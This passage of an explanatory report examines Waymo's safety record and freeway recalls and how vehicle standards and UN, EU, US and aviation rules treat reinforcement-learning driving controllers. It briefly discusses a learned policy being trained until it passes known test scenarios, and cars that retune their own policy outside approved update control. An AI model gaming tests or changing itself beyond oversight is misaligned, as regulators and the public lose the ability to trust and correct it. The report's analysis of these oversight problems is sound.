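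The human benchmark is harder to check than the arithmetic, because human drivers also cover roads and conditions that Waymo avoids. Waymo partly corrects for this by comparing its cars with human drivers in the areas where it operates. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer-reviewed, but that analysts still see it as a limitation that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.

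### Which software drove those miles

All these calculations treat the fleet as one driver with a constant crash rate, but Waymo keeps changing the software. Some of the changes appear in the recall reports that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers software older than a release of 7 November 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers versions between the releases of 20 August and 5 November 2025. Cars running those versions could stop for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing.

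Waymo responded to the next safety recall for freeway driving with another new version. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo began installing it on 16 June 2026 and finished on 29 June, one day before the end of the period covered by the 270 million miles.

Waymo's earlier totals show that little of the record comes from that version. In *From the road* (2026), Waymo reported more than 220 million miles through March, so the fleet drove about 51 million miles in the following three months, or 560,000 a day. Even if every car had received the new software on 16 June, it would account for only about 8 million miles, or 3% of the total, and earlier versions would account for the rest.

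Waymo can't easily accumulate enough miles on a single software version. The August and November 2025 releases were 77 days apart. At its spring 2026 pace, the fleet would cover about 43 million miles in that time. Even if nobody died, the upper bound on the death rate would be 7 per 100 million miles, more than six times the human rate. To reach 275 million miles, Waymo would have to leave the software unchanged for 16 months.

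Over 43 million miles, human drivers would have about 160 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their average rate, about 29. That is enough for an assessor to notice soon if a new release doubled Waymo's rate.

Combining versions is also fairly reasonable, because successive releases probably share most of their design and the record hasn't become noticeably worse. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) put the total at 127 million in September 2025, so more than half of the 270 million miles came in the following nine months. The cumulative reduction in injury crashes was 82% at the end of both March and June. If the method and the mix of roads stayed the same, the reduction in the second quarter alone must have been between about 77% and 87% for both rounded figures to be right.

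So there is fairly good evidence that the average held up from one release to the next. This doesn't rule out a new fault in a rare situation, or an old one that an update failed to remove. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether an update had failed to remove a fault involving school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after the date Waymo gave for deploying the remedy.

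### Closed lanes on the freeway

The freeway recall is a more detailed example of a fix that failed. The recall report describes six cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

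Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the new recall documents that Waymo's cars began having closed-lane incidents again in the autumn, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one case, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car apparently tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane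 incidents.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson calls the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" and says they happened after corrective measures were taken in response to the May incidents. Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

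Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy. The other concerns police and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

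None of these sources attributes the incidents to reinforcement learning. A badly weighted reward could lead a policy to drive through cones to avoid another hazard, but so could bad training examples or a hand-written rule with the wrong priorities. The Driver may also have failed to recognise the construction zone, which would be a perception error. Too little has been published about which parts of the Driver were trained by which method for outsiders to tell these explanations apart.

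The incidents show the limits of both safeguards. The June update went through Waymo's process for changing software, but cars still entered closed lanes four months later. The validation layer, which Waymo had described the previous December, didn't keep them out either. It may have failed to recognise the closures or treated entering them as acceptable. The recall report doesn't mention the layer.

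The crash statistics couldn't have revealed the problem in advance, because a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds miles to the record but no crashes. The statistics also apply less well to freeways, because the human crash rates used for comparison are for surface streets, according to an earlier version of Waymo's safety page.

It is also unclear whether the June update helped. Waymo's fleet grew between the two freeway recalls, and the incident reports don't include the number of freeway miles the cars drove before and after the update, so eleven incidents in about six weeks could be a higher rate than in the spring or a much lower one.

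Central control of the fleet let Waymo respond quickly. After the Bay Area incidents, it needed four weeks to begin installing new software but only a day to restrict freeway driving. It had reacted similarly to flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* covers the system as it was before operational changes on 20 April 2026, the day an empty car met an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Restricting where the cars may drive doesn't require anyone to understand or retrain the network, but it works only for dangers that Waymo can link to a place or type of road.

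Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that city rides continued after the November order and that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Before the DMV lifts the restriction, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

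## What standards and vehicle regulations require of a learned controller

In the European Union and many other places, an authority must examine and approve a vehicle's design before the manufacturer can sell the first vehicle. This *type approval* covers every vehicle built to that design. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator intervenes if a defect appears. California likewise barred Waymo's cars from its freeways only after they had repeatedly entered closed lanes.

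For an RL controller, the most important questions are whether people must be able to interpret the controller itself or only the argument that it is safe, and what happens if its parameters change after approval. Most of the rules require only that people can interpret the argument. They treat parameter changes as software updates, on the assumption that the manufacturer makes them.

### Four safety standards

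Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but manufacturers use them to support their case to an authority. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard behind the V-model, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the harm could occur, and how well people could control the hazard. The rating determines how rigorous the development must be.

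ISO 26262 has no specific requirements for machine learning, and its focus on malfunctions is a poor fit for a learned policy. A network that does its arithmetic correctly has not malfunctioned, even if it steers the car into a wall. When reflections made Ivanov and colleagues' racing car crash, every component was working as designed.

ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, which arise when the intended behaviour is inadequate or people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They change the design to address known hazards and test widely for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. The reflective corridor was an unknown hazard until the first crash. The standard deals with machine learning mainly in a guidance annex.

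ISO/PAS 8800 addresses machine learning directly. Its scope clause, in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, covers AI in series-production road vehicles. The document describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk", but the clause doesn't call for an interpretable network. It also leaves out the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so developers have to work out how the document applies to a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

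UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and the way the company operates it. It lists topics the safety case must cover, including machine learning, but lets the developer choose the design and tests. An opaque network is acceptable if the argument and evidence in the safety case are sound.

ISO 26262 and UL 4600 both require engineers to assess how a change affects safety. If the car made a change by itself, engineers would not know about it before it took effect, so they could not assess it in advance.

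### The new UN regulation

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that grant type approvals and recognise each other's. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for members of a separate agreement, including the United States and China, and each member decides how to bring it into national law.

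Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

The central principle of the UNECE's draft global regulation, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited *safety management system*, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life, and must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. They must also submit a safety case and monitor the vehicles after release.

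The regulation contains few numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this "safety assurance" approach with explicit performance metrics. A co-chair of the drafting group explains, in session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". A manufacturer would therefore propose and justify its own limits, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. Evidence that the car stays within these limits could include a reachability proof, a safety filter, test drives or a record of driverless miles.

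Regulators are still discussing whether opaque controllers need extra rules. Japan raised the issue in an October 2026 paper on end-to-end systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Japan is concerned that outsiders can see little of how the network reaches a decision, that the network's behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may not be able to find the cause of a crash. It proposes deciding whether such systems need their own requirements before amending the regulatory text. A second phase of drafting, which starts in The Hague on 7 December 2026, will cover end-to-end AI among other subjects and must produce proposals by January 2029.

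The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, recommends in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that authorities guarantee a sufficient level of explainability, "even more so when self-learning AI tools are used". The report's glossary calls a system explainable if it can express the important factors behind a result in a way that people understand, but the definition doesn't require testing whether those factors caused the result. A manufacturer might therefore try to satisfy it with the kind of heat map that misled researchers about game-playing agents.

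### Approval in the European Union

EU authorities currently approve fully automated vehicles under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The European Commission explains in the regulation's recitals that automated driving systems are too complex to assess with performance requirements and tests alone. The manufacturer must also supply documentation showing that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime.

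The European Commission (2026) has since amended the regulation, partly to align it with the UN rules. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, still assesses the system against technical specifications, and automated valet parking now has its own set. Neither the recital nor the article on type approval requires a controller that people can read. But because the documentation has to cover the system's lifetime, a manufacturer whose cars kept learning while in use would need to show that the cars stay safe after every change.

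Older rules with fixed limits can exclude a learned controller even if it is safe. In slides on UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that steer while a human driver supervises, the European Commission explains that end-to-end networks may not meet every requirement. Engineers cannot always hold such a network to a specific limit, and a repeated test may give a different result. Under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, a manufacturer can instead apply for a new-technology exemption, which requires evidence of at least equivalent safety.

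The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) wrote in February that no specific EU regulations existed for AI software in vehicles, and described the AI Act as a framework that applies across sectors. The Act affects cars mostly indirectly, because Article 2 exempts products covered by vehicle type-approval law from most of its provisions. However, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules for AI safety components.

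One of those requirements, in Article 13, is that a system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". For a robotaxi company, that could mean understanding why the car stopped, which does not require understanding the network's internal workings.

The Act also covers systems that keep learning in use. Article 15 requires developers to limit the risk that a system's own biased outputs distort what it learns next. Under Article 43, a change doesn't trigger a new assessment if the provider planned and documented it at the time of the original one. This rule would suit restricted online adaptation well, but the Commission doesn't have to take Article 43 into account for vehicles.

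### The United States and China

United States federal law does not require an automated driving system to be approved before it goes on the road, so no approval has to be renewed when the system's parameters change. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory is expected to start adopting all or part of the global regulation, or to notify WP.29 in writing if it cannot.

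So far NHTSA relies mainly on guidance and reporting. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency plans to update its voluntary guidance, possibly with chapters on safety cases, work zones and monitoring after deployment. The public can comment until 31 July 2027. NHTSA is also renewing and streamlining its requirement to report incidents involving automated vehicles.

Other federal work aims to remove obstacles to automated vehicles. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), NHTSA published 14 final rules on 3 June deleting obsolete text from its safety standards, and commenters had singled out requirements for manual controls as a possible barrier. States can be stricter, as the California order shows.

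China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that her country's regulation builds on the draft global rules and adds more detailed provisions.

### Changing the policy after approval

UN Regulation 156, which the EU also applies, requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, a manufacturer must identify the vehicles that will receive it, check that it is compatible with them, and assess whether it affects anything that the type approval covers. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority, which may extend the approval or require new tests. An identification number links the software in the car to the approved version.

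The regulation doesn't mention machine learning, but it defines an update as a package that installs a new version, including a change to configuration parameters. Sending new weights to a car would therefore count as an update even if the code stayed the same. A policy that adjusts its own weights fits this definition poorly, because the car receives no package.

Learning in use has come up for years at GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one speaker in early 2021 listed continuous learning in an individual vehicle, rather than across the fleet, among the issues regulators had to address, but GRVA ran out of time to discuss the proposal further. Abate (2021), in slides on AI in vehicles, gave the usual position that engineers test software before deployment, whether or not a learning algorithm wrote it, and that later changes go through the update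 management system.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that at a September 2022 meeting, the carmakers' association OICA supported GRVA's view that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval under Regulation 156 "before deployment". An expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) added that developers would need to freeze and test such software first. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in 2023 the ITU's expert advised GRVA to consider a general ban on online learning in vehicles.

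These statements show how officials and manufacturers read the rules but have no legal force. The work list for the second phase of Regulation 185 includes "software parameter adaptation" and "system updates and thresholds". GlobalAutoRegs' summary defines neither term, but the first probably covers a car that retunes its own steering.

The Netherlands proposed a looser approach in October 2026. Auditors would examine a manufacturer's *AI management system*, which covers data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. Authorities would then not need to use special test procedures for AI products or reapprove each model update.

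This would make frequent updates much easier, and a well-run company might fix faults sooner. But a good process does not guarantee a good network, as the racing-car study showed, and an update can change behaviour it was not meant to affect. The Dutch proposal would be safe only if the manufacturer's own tests caught such changes before release.

### A week of snow

Suppose a type-approved car runs slightly wide on snowy bends. Within a week, it retunes its own steering policy to turn in earlier and more gently. Alternatively, the car sends its recordings to the manufacturer, whose engineers train a new policy, test it and send it to the fleet. Suppose both routes produce exactly the same parameters.

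The fleet update follows the process set out in Regulation 156. The engineers know about the change in advance, so they can check that the car still steers properly on dry roads and has kept its earlier abilities. Steering is part of the approved system, so the manufacturer submits the change and the new evidence to the authority. Once the authority agrees, every car gets the same version, and an investigator can later find out which version was controlling a car.

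When the car changes its own parameters, nobody assesses the change first. The identification number still refers to the approved parameters, which the car no longer uses. A car that stayed parked that week has a different policy under the same number. GRVA's 2022 interpretation was that the new version needed approval before the car used it, so the car does not comply, even though its parameters are identical to those of the approved update. This conclusion depends on interpretation because Regulation 156 does not expressly ban learning.

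A manufacturer might avoid the problem by getting the adaptation approved in advance. If the car may change only its estimate of the road's grip, and the manufacturer has tested the whole range of estimates, then lowering the estimate in snow is part of the approved software's behavior. This would not work for a policy with thousands of free weights. A safety filter with its own proof could still limit what the car does, but the authority would have to accept that the proof covers only the filter's constraints and not, for example, how smoothly the car steers.

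The approved route is slow. Waymo needed weeks to prepare new software after the Bay Area incidents, and with an outside authority involved, the snow could easily melt before the update arrived. In the United States, federal law would allow either route without prior approval. If the new steering turned out to be dangerous, the manufacturer would have to recall the cars. With the self-taught version, it would first have to find out which cars had learned the new steering.

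### Evidence designed for reinforcement learning

Aviation authorities face the same problem, and Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024) at Delft University of Technology have drafted requirements specifically for RL. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* sorts applications into four levels by how much harm a failure could do and how much authority the software has. A Level D failure only reduces safety margins, and a human operator can make up for it, while a Level A failure could kill many people. An applicant who is unsure must assume the higher level, and each level includes the requirements of those below it.

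| Level | Training environment | Actions | Changes after certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Applicant declares it a fair representation | No forbidden actions in the most common states | Applicant declares that existing functions still work |
| C | Simulator with proven similarity to real operation | Analysis also covers sequences of actions | Extensive robustness tests |
| B | Main uncertainties also identified and tested | No temporary moves into bad states | Retraining requires new certification |
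| A | Real but safe operation, or a high-fidelity simulator; all uncertainties tested | Safeguards and contingency plans for bad actions | Any change requires new certification |

The ban on temporary bad states exists because an RL policy that maximises long-term reward may pass through a dangerous state to reach a better one, as a car might squeeze through a narrow gap to save time. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the ban limits what the policy can try in training and may make the resulting policy less efficient.

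They also require evidence about the machine that the policy controls, because a policy implicitly learns how quickly that machine responds. At Level A, training must use real data from the machine, and a safeguard must limit the policy's control when the machine stops performing as expected, for example if a car's brakes are worn. The applicant must also submit the policy, which can include the actor, the critic, all the weights and the stored experience, along with an analysis of the policy's response time.

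Interpretability matters more here than in the vehicle rules. Applicants must justify their choice of algorithm, and may use a hard-to-understand one only if the task requires it. At Levels A and B, a policy stored as a table must be fully analysed to show which action follows from each state. A neural network cannot be analysed this way, so its use "must be limited to previously tested state/action combinations".

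This is feasible only for very small problems. The lane-keeping car described at the beginning has two inputs. Testing it at every centimetre across a 3-metre lane and every tenth of a degree up to 10 degrees either way takes 301 × 201, or about 60,500, tests. The racing car has 21 distance readings. With only ten values for each, there are 10²¹ combinations, which would take about 32 million years to test at a million tests per second. The lane-keeping tests would also leave gaps between the points. A reachability proof would cover those gaps, but none of the requirements includes a formal proof.

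In the snow example, the TU Delft rules are stricter than Regulation 156. At Level A, both the fleet update and the car's own adjustment need a complete new certification. Snow should also have been among the uncertainties tested before the first certification. If it had been, the car might not have needed to learn anything. Ribeiro and colleagues call the framework a stepping stone and plan to try it next on applications that are nearly ready for use.

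### The dispute over safety cases

The usual objection to safety cases is that a company writes the argument for its own product. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, when they should look for ways it could fail. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

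Defenders reply that this was a bad safety case and not a reason to abandon the method. Haddon-Cave himself recommended shorter, clearer cases written by people who know the system. Regulation 185 also supplements the manufacturer's argument with audits and monitoring. But auditors must be able to find flaws in arguments about reward functions or simulators, and the ITF warns that the necessary skills are concentrated in private companies.

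Critics also object that without fixed limits, two authorities could judge the same evidence differently. A British paper from October 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. GRVA's workshop has dealt with nearly 60 requests to change a guidance document meant to make authorities apply the rules consistently. WP.29 is due to adopt the guidance in March 2027.

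Fixed tests are a particular problem for a learned controller because a manufacturer that knows the scenarios can train the policy until it passes them. The ITF therefore wants authorities to keep updating and randomising their scenarios, which would serve the same purpose as the hidden scenes in *Keep or Roll Back?*.

A safety case can also neglect the vehicle's user. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, points out in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that showing a vehicle can perform the driving task doesn't ensure that an ordinary driver will know how to operate the system safely.

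Much therefore depends on monitoring vehicles in service. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that findings from these vehicles should explicitly lead to corrective action and a review of the approval. It also presented research on warning signs before a crash, using recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88.3% of the time, and time to collision did so 83.2% of the time.

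Such indicators could show, before anyone is hurt, that an update makes cars follow too closely. They might not have shown Waymo's problem, because a car that drives alone into a closed lane may have nothing in front of it.
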